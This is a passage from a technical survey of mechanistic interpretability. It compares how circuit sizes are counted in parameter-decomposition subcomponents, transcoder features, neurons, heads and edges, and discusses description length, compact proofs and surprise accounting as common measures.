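The main advantage of subcomponents over the units in earlier sections is that they can represent a computation that several attention heads share, because a subcomponent of a query or key matrix covers all the heads in a layer. Counting heads assumes that each head is one part, and transcoders cover only the MLP blocks.

With the query and key matrices both written as sums of subcomponents, and leaving out an adjustment for distance, the match between a query at one position and a key at another in head $h$ becomes

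$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (x \cdot v_c)\,(u_c^h \cdot u_{c'}^h)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x').$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the vectors at the two positions, $c$ runs over the query subcomponents, $c'$ runs over the key subcomponents, and $u^h$ is the part of an output vector that belongs to head $h$. The model's second attention layer has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which gives 720 pairs. Each pair's contribution can be examined separately.

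One pair is responsible for attention to recent tokens. Both its members are important at more than 96% of positions, and they interact most strongly at short distances in several of the layer's six heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the pair's query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating other query subcomponents made almost no difference. The usual analysis would single out only one of these heads, calling it the previous-token head because it gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token.

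The same query subcomponent also combines with a different key subcomponent to direct attention to punctuation and line breaks, again in most of the heads. A count of heads would attribute both behaviours to overlapping sets of heads, whereas a count of subcomponents separates them because they use different key subcomponents.

The ablation is stronger evidence than the weights alone. No query or key subcomponent in this layer has all its weight in one head, but some spread is unsurprising because the method allows every subcomponent to cover all the heads. Some computations rely on only a few heads. For example, a query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" works mainly through one head and to a lesser extent through a second. It attends to an earlier "it" or "there", as in "it is" and "there seems".

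### Three ways to compare subcomponents with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether subcomponents give shorter explanations than transcoder features. They replaced all four MLP blocks at once and measured how much worse the model predicted text for a given number of active units. They used three counts, because a subcomponent and a feature are different sizes:

- *Active units per module* counts features for each transcoder and subcomponents for each weight matrix. This favours the decomposition, since an MLP block has two matrices.
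- *Active units per MLP output* corrects for the two matrices. It also corrects for cross-layer transcoders, whose features contribute to several layers' outputs.
- *Active parameters* counts the numbers inside the active units.

The model's dimensions show how far these counts can diverge. Suppose every module has ten active units. Averaged over the four layers, one MLP block would then have these totals:

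| Count | Subcomponents | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units per module | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Active units per MLP output | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Active parameters | 76,800 | 15,360 | 26,880 |

The methods tie on the first count, but on the third, the subcomponents use five times as many parameters as the per-layer transcoder. Comparing only active units per module could therefore have favoured subcomponents simply because each one is larger.

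In the experiment, by all three counts, the decomposition damaged the model's predictions less than either kind of transcoder of the same size. But the decomposition was trained to preserve the model's final output, which is also what the test measures, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each MLP block's output separately.

The team then trained new transcoders on the final output. During training, each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations ("clean inputs") or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders ("inputs with errors"). The table shows the increase in prediction loss when all four blocks are replaced, so lower is better.

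| Method | Tested on clean inputs | Tested on inputs with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on inputs with errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
| Subcomponents | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

With matched objectives, the decomposition no longer does best on every test. The best transcoders beat it when the test matches their training but fail badly otherwise. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learned to compensate for particular errors instead of imitating each block, and they see the decomposition's somewhat higher loss as a consequence of its faithfulness.

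That is a reasonable reading of the failures, but it changes what the experiment shows, from subcomponents giving smaller explanations at equal accuracy to their accuracy depending less on how the test is set up. The size advantage in the original comparison came at least partly from the training objective, much as the larger neuron circuits in Llama came partly from a poor ranking method.

### How much of the model the active subcomponents preserve

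The figure of 205 should also come with a measure of accuracy. Bushnaq and colleagues report the model's prediction loss under several masks, all without the leftover matrices $\Delta$. They convert each loss into the share of training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Prediction loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
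| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The fourth row corresponds to the count of 205. With only those subcomponents running, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its training. The loss rises by only 0.23, but small improvements take a lot of compute late in training, so the active subcomponents miss much of what the model learned then.

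Adversarial masks do far more damage. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320, when the output no longer resembles the original. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are therefore very important.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't be expected to resist such attacks completely. Suppose 9,000 inactive subcomponents each shift a logit by 0.01, half up and half down in no particular pattern, so that together they almost cancel. An adversary that removes only those pushing down leaves a shift of 45, even though none of them matters individually. To limit this, the tests use the same adversarial masks for every text in a batch, so the adversary can't tailor its choice to one text. The team expects that better decompositions could withstand much stronger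 attacks, but doesn't know how much resistance is enough.

### Six subcomponents or 150

The choice of ablation strongly affects the size of individual circuits. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importances that only had to preserve this prediction. The circuit had 150 subcomponents, counted separately at each token position, when they used random and adversarial masks, and six when they simply removed the unimportant subcomponents.

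The six are easy to interpret. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The six alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, which is higher than in the full model. Under an adversarial mask, that probability falls below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the larger circuit. The six match the strongest pathways among the 150, so they capture the main routes correctly, but they leave out the parts that suppress competing predictions.

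The two circuits differed in the penalty on importance as well as in the ablation. The penalty was about 11 times stronger for the smaller circuit, which would have reduced its size anyway. A prompt in which the model has to close an angle bracket gives a better comparison. The penalties there differed only by a factor of two, and the circuits still had 158 and 14 subcomponents.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe that a large share of published circuits have the same weakness, because researchers usually test a circuit with one fixed way of removing everything else. This criticism applies to Edge Pruning and to the weight-sparse circuits, since Gao and colleagues learn which nodes to keep and hold the others at their averages. A defender could answer that those circuits explain a choice between two tokens, not the model's entire output, and that an adversary can exploit harmless noise. But the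 string-closing circuit's count of nine edges depends on the ablation at least as much as a count of heads or neurons does.

Even the graph with 150 subcomponents leaves some of the model's computation uncounted. Each edge is a single gradient-based number for how strongly one subcomponent affects another on one prompt. Inside an MLP block, many subcomponents feed the same 3,072 neurons, where the nonlinearity combines their contributions in ways that one number can't describe. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

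## Whether sizes in different units can be compared

Researchers have reported circuits of 26 heads, 200 neurons, 86 features, nine weight edges and 150 subcomponents. One view is that these totals measure the same thing on different scales, so it should be possible to convert between them. Mueller and colleagues built a conversion into their benchmark to rank methods on one scale, whichever parts the methods select. The other view is that a list of heads and a list of neurons describe different aspects of a network, so no conversion factor relates them. The best evidence for this view comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, in which Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and circuits of neurons for the same tasks and found that the two kinds had nearly opposite properties.

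### The weighted edge count

The benchmark's conversion uses the component edge as its common unit. If a circuit contains a whole component, it counts as containing every edge that leaves that component. If it contains only some of the component's output coordinates, it counts as containing that fraction of each edge. The size of a circuit $C$ is then

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|},$$

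where $u$ and $v$ are components, $N_u$ is the set of output coordinates of $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of coordinates in the circuit. Dividing by the number of edges in the whole graph gives a percentage.

Suppose a component has 20 outgoing edges, and a circuit keeps all of them but only 77 of the component's 768 output coordinates. Each edge then counts as 77/768, or about 0.1, so the component adds about 2 edges to the circuit's size. If another circuit kept all 768 coordinates but only two of the edges, the component would also add 2 edges to its size, even though the two circuits preserve different information.

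The rule assumes that every coordinate carries an equal share of what the component passes on, but the shares depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the component writes a single signal, always along the same direction. If we rotate the residual stream's coordinates so that this direction becomes the first axis, one coordinate holds the entire signal, and keeping it counts as 20/768, or about 0.03 edges. A different rotation spreads the signal evenly over all 768 coordinates, and keeping them all counts as 20 edges. The network computes the same function either way, but the size of the circuit differs by a factor of 768.

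The edge count also depends on how deep in the network a component is. In the 32,491-edge graph of GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, the name mover head 9.9 has 76, and a head in the last layer has two. All these heads have the same number of weights, but the first-layer head has more than five times as many outgoing edges as 9.9.

The formula does not extend to dictionary features in an obvious way. Dividing by the number of features in the dictionary would make a feature from a dictionary of 64,000 count for a quarter as much as an identical feature from a dictionary of 16,000.

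### What the benchmark found

The table compares edge circuits with node circuits by the area between the faithfulness curve and perfect faithfulness, so a smaller area is better. Integrated gradients rank the parts in both cases.

| Task and model | Edges | Nodes | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
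| Multiple-choice colour questions, Gemma 2 2B | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Edges did much better than nodes, partly because of the conversion. Mueller and colleagues point out that adding a node adds many edges, so node circuits can't be as sparse as edge circuits. The "nodes" are also single output coordinates, because even one whole component would exceed the smallest size limits. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many of these coordinates as neurons, so the poor node scores shouldn't be taken as evidence against neurons.

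The order can also reverse on the benchmark's other score, the area under the curve, where higher is better and values can exceed 1. On the colour questions, node circuits scored highest of any method in two models. They scored 1.71 in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 1.64 for the best edge method, and 1.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.05.

Neither area measures circuit size directly. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at every tested size below 1% of the edges and 1 from there on, the area between its curve and perfect faithfulness would be about 0.007. If the jump came at 10% instead, the area would be about 0.07. A tenfold difference in the size of the smallest faithful circuit would therefore change the score by less than 0.07, because larger circuits take up most of the range of sizes that the area covers.

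Another part of the benchmark compares dictionary features with coordinates directly. It tries to find which units of a hidden vector carry a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer among four choices. The researchers run the model on one question, set the selected units to the values they have on another question, and check whether the answer changes as a simple program predicts. The same masking method selects both features and coordinates, so only the type of unit differs.

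Coordinates did at least as well as features. On the easy science questions in Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers, the answer matched the prediction for the position variable 63% of the time with coordinates and 54% with features. On facts about cities, coordinates led by one to four percentage points. Coordinates aren't the best possible units, though, since directions learned with the help of the program reached 76% on the position variable. Arad and colleagues report significant further gains from low-dimensional and nonlinear projections in the later competition.

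These results are evidence about which units are useful, but not about which give the shorter explanation, because the score measures only accuracy and not the number of units the mask keeps.

### The same tasks in components and in neurons

Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, indirect objects, multiple-choice colour questions, and easy and challenging science questions. Their five models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, along with Qwen3 4B. These have between 234 and 1,188 components, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. For each model, task and unit, they followed the same steps:

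1. Score every unit on each of 1,000 examples, using either integrated gradients or relevance patching.
2. Keep the top 10% of units on each example. This is the example's circuit.
3. Collect the units that appear in at least half of the example circuits. This is the task's circuit.
4. Set the activations of the task's circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 other examples.

They then measured two properties. Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over examples. It is high if the model relies on the same units every time. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average accuracy it loses when the circuits of the other five tasks are ablated. A gap near zero means that ablating a task's own circuit hurts it about as much as ablating another task's circuit does on average.

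| Measure | Ranking method | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap | Integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean specificity gap | Relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are therefore consistent but barely specific to their task, while neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent. With integrated gradients, the neuron gap ranged from 19.9 points in the base Llama model to 43.5 in Qwen3 4B. Mean ablation gave the same pattern, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons. The indirect object task was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

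The recurring components seem to be general-purpose. In the base Llama model, 17 components belong to the circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One of the heads attends 7.9 times as much to the start-of-text marker as to the body of the prompt. Ablating components like these damages performance on almost any task.

A plausible reason for the low reuse among neurons is that some respond to sums with a particular last digit, as Arora and colleagues found. A neuron for sums ending in 7 would belong in the circuits of only about a tenth of addition problems, so it would never reach the 50% threshold. A count of neurons for one sum and a count of components for addition in general would then measure different things, even if both were accurate.

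Components are consistent across examples partly because there are so few of them. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of the components has 24. With integrated gradients, the average example circuit in this model contained between 20 and 24 MLP blocks, depending on the task. Any two sets of 22 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 18, so reuse would have been high even if the examples were largely unrelated. The small number of components can't explain the whole difference between components and neurons, because neurons had much lower reuse at every percentage tested, from 1% to 30%.

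A more serious problem is that the two ranking methods select different components for the same task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one. At the component level, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the list of components more than changing the task did. The contrast between components and neurons is more reliable than any individual circuit because it appears with both methods.

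### Dictionary features as a third unit

Dictionary features might combine the advantages of both, since each is supposed to represent one concept wherever it occurs. In an appendix, Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, using public dictionaries with about 16,000 features for the residual stream after each layer.

| Gemma 2 2B, integrated gradients | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
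| Units in total | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
| Reuse | at least 91% on every task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap, as a share of the original accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Features behaved much like neurons. Most of their advantage in reuse came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Dictionaries four times as wide gave the same reuse on two of the three tasks tested and slightly less on addition.

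In the indirect-object task, features can matter even when they vary between examples. Ablating the 256 features that most examples shared left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top 10% of features reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from one example to the next.

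The average task circuit had about a tenth as many features as neurons (226 compared with 2,242), but "10%" had a different meaning for features. Only features whose activation differed between the original and altered prompts received a score, and the researchers kept 10% of those, not 10% of the whole dictionary. Each example circuit therefore had roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features, compared with about 24,000 neurons, so the feature circuits were already 8 to 22 times smaller before any test of what they do. Ablating 226 features did about as much damage as ablating 2,242 neurons, but the experiment doesn't show that a smaller set of neurons would have done less damage.

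### One set of edges under two tests

Edges and components are also hard to compare because a researcher can list one and test the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures how much difference this makes. The model has to copy from a random sequence, producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training text and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

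The circuits for different bands looked different, with an average overlap of only 0.37 between pairs in the largest model. However, circuits from separate runs on the same band had an overlap of 0.39, so most of the variation came from the search. The differences also had little effect on what the circuits could do. Adding the edges found for only one band to the edges common to all five conditions raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band itself.

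They then tested the common edges in two ways. The edge-level test keeps only the listed edges and ablates the rest. The source-level test keeps all outgoing edges of any component that has at least one listed edge. Across the five models, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 in the edge-level test and between 0.51 and 0.99 in the source-level test. The two accuracies differed by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest, although the list of edges was the same.

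For example, the idealised copying circuit in the two-layer transformer from the ACDC experiments has 7 edges when each head is one node. These edges start from four sources: the input, head 0.0, head 1.5 and head 1.6. The input has 17 outgoing edges, head 0.0 has nine, and the other two have one each. A source-level test would keep all 28 of these edges, four times as many as the circuit has. Two circuits with different edges from the same four sources would get identical scores, because the test would keep the same 28 edges for both.

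The weighted edge count counts a whole component as all its outgoing edges, which gives 28 here. The source-level test keeps those same 28 edges, which supports this part of the measure. A researcher who reports 7 edges with a source-level score describes the size of one circuit and the faithfulness of another.

### Three effects of changing the unit

Changing the unit can alter a reported size in three ways, which published comparisons usually mix together:

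- *The total changes.* Gemma 2 2B has 234 components and 239,616 neurons, so a list of neurons can be much longer simply because there are more of them to list.
- *The contents of each unit change.* One MLP block in that model contains 9,216 neurons, and keeping the block keeps all of them, including those that do nothing for the task.
- *The ranking changes.* A researcher who scores blocks may select different parts of the network from one who scores neurons.

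Ranking neurons can also select a different part of the network than ranking blocks. With Li and Subramani's scores, a block's score is in principle the sum of its neurons' scores, because the down-projection is linear. Suppose block A has 1,000 neurons that each contribute 0.01, and block B has one neuron that contributes 4 and another that contributes −4. Block A scores 10 and block B scores 0, so a ranking of blocks puts A first. If researchers rank neurons by the absolute value of their scores, the two neurons in B come first and those in A come last, so the neuron circuit is not a more detailed version of the block circuit.

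Researchers often report percentages to make sizes comparable. A percentage corrects for the total, but it still depends on how many parts the architecture has, as the copying circuits show. The last column gives the approximate number of edges, calculated from the other two.

| Model | Edges in the graph | Average share kept | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 |
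| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 |

The smallest model has the largest circuit by percentage and the smallest by count. Pythia-1b has fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410m despite having more parameters, so its circuit is about twice as large by percentage and about a quarter as large by count. The circuits also differ in faithfulness, so neither column cleanly compares how compact the mechanisms are. The count better indicates how much a person would have to read, while the percentage describes how selective the circuit is within its graph. Reporting the count with the size of the graph gives readers both measures.

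Percentages don't correct for how much each unit contains. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% of components included 20 to 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, and therefore 77% to 91% of the model's neurons. That circuit has the same nominal size as one made of the top 10% of neurons, but it includes about eight or nine times as much of the MLP computation. Percentages also can't correct for a change in ranking, because dividing by a total doesn't change which parts are included.

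### An experiment that varies only the unit

A fair comparison would hold the model, the task, the ablation and the faithfulness fixed. It could work as follows:

1. Choose one model and one set of prompts, and leave the attention heads running throughout.
2. Divide the MLP blocks in three ways: into whole blocks, output coordinates and neurons.
3. Use mean ablation at the same token positions in each case, so that a faithfulness of 0 or 1 has the same meaning for all three units.
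4. Search for circuits with several ranking methods, and for each unit keep the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed faithfulness, such as 90%.
5. Compare the circuits by number of units, number of weights, reuse and specificity.

Using several methods matters because a method that ranks one kind of unit well may rank another badly. For example, relevance patching helped with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B but not with edges between components.

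Arora and colleagues come closest to this design when they compare neurons with output coordinates, and the remaining uncertainty in their comparison is mostly about the search. Li and Subramani hold the model, task and ablation fixed, but they compare circuits at the same percentage instead of the same faithfulness. They also measure the damage from removing a circuit, not how well the circuit works alone. Mueller and colleagues test circuits alone, but their comparison of nodes with edges depends on the weighted edge count, which is already based on an assumption about how nodes and edges relate.

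Dictionary features would be harder to include because of their error terms, so researchers would need to report results both with and without them.

Even a well-controlled experiment would give a ratio for only one model and one task. The ratio could be used to convert sizes from one unit to another only if it stayed roughly constant across tasks. Nobody has tested this for circuit sizes at equal faithfulness, but the results for reuse suggest it may not. In Gemma 2 2B, switching from neurons to features raised reuse tenfold on addition, while on Boolean expressions and the two sets of science questions reuse stayed between 2% and 5%.

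## Whether bits can serve as a common currency

Nobody has found a rate for converting heads into neurons or features. Some researchers therefore propose measuring an explanation by its description length, the number of bits it takes up when written in a stated code, instead of counting its parts. A list of heads and a list of neurons can both be encoded this way, so both have a length in bits.

### Two-part codes

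A code assigns a string of bits to every possible message. If there are $N$ messages and the code gives them all strings of the same length, each one takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If some messages are more likely than others, a good code gives the likely ones shorter strings, and a message with probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits.

The minimum description length (MDL) principle uses such codes to choose between explanations. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, credits it to Jorma Rissanen and presents learning as a form of data compression. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) sets it up with two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the same inputs. Alice has to send Bob the matching outputs. In a two-part code, she first sends a hypothesis $H$ and then whatever Bob needs to recover the data $D$ exactly:

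$$L(D) = L(H) + L(D \mid H).$$

Suppose Alice and Bob have the same 1,000 unfinished sentences, and Alice wants to tell Bob whether a language model continues each one with "is" or "are". She can send one bit per sentence, or she can send a rule and a list of exceptions. The rule lengths below are invented, and the list of exceptions includes 10 bits for the number of exceptions.

| Rule | Exceptions | Bits for the rule | Bits for the rest | Total |
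|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The verb agrees with the nearest noun | 100 | 50 | 474 | 524 |
| The verb agrees with the subject | 10 | 80 | 88 | 168 |

The second rule is longer, but it saves far more bits than it adds. A two-part code therefore measures both size and faithfulness in bits, with the first part measuring how long the explanation is and the second how much it gets wrong.

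### The cost of naming a circuit

The simplest message about a circuit says which parts belong to it. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ parts from $N$, so naming one choice takes

$$\log_2 \binom{N}{k} \text{ bits}.$$

*Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* uses the same formula for the second part of its code. The formula gives about 95 bits for the indirect-object circuit, which contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and about 700 bits for ACDC's greater-than circuit, which contains 68 of about 32,000 edges. These circuits perform different tasks, so the figures aren't evidence that heads give shorter explanations than edges.

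The indirect-object circuit also exists as a graph of 1,041 edges. Naming those edges as an arbitrary choice from 32,923 takes about 6,660 bits, 70 times as many as naming the heads. But the edges aren't arbitrary, because the ACDC researchers derived them from a diagram of seven classes of heads. Alice could instead send the following:

- the 26 heads (95 bits);
- the class of each head (73 bits);
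- for each ordered pair of classes, whether the first feeds the queries, keys or values of the second (147 bits).

That makes 315 bits, plus a short rule for drawing the remaining edges. A description length is an upper bound, like a published circuit size, because someone may find a shorter code.

So far, Bob learns which heads matter but not what is in them. If he doesn't have the model, Alice also has to send their weights. At 8 bits a weight, the 26 heads take about 41 million bits. Compare them with an imaginary circuit of 200 neurons in the same model:

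| Circuit in GPT-2 small | Bits to name the parts | Bits for their weights |
|---|---|---|
| 26 heads | 95 | 40.9 million |
| 200 neurons | 1,790 | 2.5 million |

The heads take about 19 times fewer bits to describe if Bob already has the weights, but about 17 times more if he doesn't. Converting to bits hasn't settled which circuit is smaller, because the answer depends on what we assume Bob has.

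Both assumptions are defensible. Anyone studying GPT-2 small can download it, so counting the bits in its weights seems pointless. But someone given only the name "head 9.9" would still have to work out what the head does from its 196,608 weights. A better message would replace the weights with a description, such as "copies the name it attends to", and then correct it wherever the head behaves differently. Wang and colleagues supply descriptions of this kind, but they don't calculate how many bits the corrections would take.

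### Compressing dictionary features

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once. For each token, the sender then lists the active features and their strengths. With $L_0$ active features out of $D$, and $B$ bits for each strength, this takes at most about

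$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) \text{ bits per token}.$$

A public dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small has 25,000 features, with about 65 active at a time. Identifying the active features and giving the strength of each at 7 bits takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

The sparsest possible dictionary doesn't give the shortest message. If a dictionary had one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, only one feature would be active at a time, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits, and the formula gives a total of 2,006. The paper prints 13,993 because the two terms were multiplied instead of added. The ordinary dictionary has the shortest message with either figure, although Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that the comparison favours it, because its reconstruction loses 7% of the variance and the other two lose nothing.

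These totals leave out the decoder, whose size is fixed while the rest grows with the amount of text. It has 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. At a saving of roughly 4,000 bits per token, the dictionary needs about 39,000 tokens to offset the decoder's size. This makes the argument over whether to count dictionaries more exact, because a dictionary that has to be sent along with the explanation reduces the total for a book but greatly increases it for a single prompt.

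The formula also accounts for dictionary size, which a feature count ignores. Between the smallest and largest GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained, the average number of active features rose by only 26%. At 7 bits for each feature's strength, the description length rises more, by 79%, from about 580 to 1,040 bits, because identifying each feature in a larger dictionary takes more bits.

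One dictionary can have fewer active features than another but need more bits per token. Suppose two concepts each occur on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. One dictionary has a feature for each concept. Another splits them into three features: the first concept alone, the second alone, and both together. Splitting always lowers the average number of active features, here from 0.20 to 0.19. But if the message records only whether each feature is active, its average length grows from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token. If the concepts occur together on 8% of tokens, splitting shortens the message from 0.938 to 0.685 bits, so a separate feature for the combination is worth having. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose comparing message lengths in this way to test when splitting is useful.

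They make a similar argument for hierarchies. Suppose half of all tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds. An ordinary dictionary might have one feature for birds and another for other animals, which together take 1.62 bits per token to send. A hierarchical code would send whether the token concerns an animal and, only if it does, whether that animal is a bird. This takes 1.5 bits per token. But the hierarchy has more active features on average, 0.75 compared with 0.5, so minimising the number of active features would rule it out.

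Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. They trained sparse autoencoders of different widths to the same reconstruction error and calculated the description length of each. Narrow dictionaries learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones learned features that looked like whole training images. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share. This supports the method, but they judged strokes to be the most meaningful parts by looking at samples, and handwritten digits are a much easier subject than language.

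### Compressing a whole explanation

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-part code to complete explanations. The hypothesis is the explanation, and the data is what the network computes. The length of the explanation measures its complexity, and the length of the corrections measures its lack of faithfulness. Since researchers have the network and can check exactly what it computes, Gauderis and colleagues set a minimum faithfulness and look for the least complex explanation that meets it, instead of adding the two lengths together.

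Complexity for a human reader is hard to calculate, so an upper bound with two parts is used instead. Representation complexity is how much it takes to write down the wiring diagram and the contents of every box in it. Interpretation complexity is how much it takes to relate those contents to concepts people have.

Their worked example calculates the first quantity for a small linear classifier with 64 inputs and four outputs, two for the kind of animal and two for its colour. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16.

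| Description of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour outputs that share a hidden layer | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same, with colour no longer using the hidden layer | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The first description has the fewest parts, since it is a single box. The third takes the fewest bits even though it has more wiring than the first, and it shows that colour and animal are separate computations. The last step saves 80 bits by removing one wire and eight weights.

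### The length of a proof

Another measure is how much checking is left once someone has an explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP block. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one less, then copies what it attends to.

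The researchers used this explanation to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it, and tried 102 proof strategies. Three of them show the range:

- The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. It needs no explanation.
- The "cubic" proof separates the head's choice of what to attend to from its copying. It then needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, because correct answers on these guarantee correct answers on the longer list.
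- The "sub-cubic" proof also uses the fact that the attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. It assumes the worst about the small effects this leaves out.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |

A proof can use facts about heads, neurons, features or directions, so we can measure its length without choosing one kind of part to count. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. Among proofs of the same kind and length, those that treated the attention scores as a rank-one matrix gave tighter bounds for models whose scores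 were closer to rank one.

Proof length still has to be reported alongside the accuracy that the proof guarantees. Without a technique that exploits how little one part of the model varies, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9% accuracy, for about the same number of operations. Proof length, as Gross and colleagues measure it, also leaves out the part that a person would read. They ignore the length of the general mathematical argument because the calculation is so much longer, so they count only the calculation that remains after the explanation has been used to shorten it.

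The main obstacle to scaling to larger models is that worst-case errors accumulate. Three matrices determine the attention scores, and a rank-one approximation of each has a small error. But a proof that approximates them separately has to allow for the worst way those errors could combine, so its bound on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee becomes useless. Parameter decomposition has the same difficulty with adversarial masks.

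### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, considers proofs about large networks unworkable for this reason. In 2024, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposed estimates instead of guarantees. A heuristic explanation assumes that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the natural estimate if the digits show no pattern.

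ARC scores such an explanation by how surprising the behaviour remains:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term is the number of bits used for facts that the explanation merely observes. The second is the improbability of the behaviour given those observations. The terms correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but both are measured in bits, so they can be added.

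The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations, although its gates look random. Its top and bottom halves use the same inputs and feed into a final gate.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
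| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row adds 15 bits and saves barely more than that, so the pattern of NOT gates is hardly worth mentioning on its own. Combined with the last observation, it shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. The circuit therefore computes "A or not A", which is always true. Its designer chose one half at random and negated it to make the other, so there is no further structure that could shorten the explanation.

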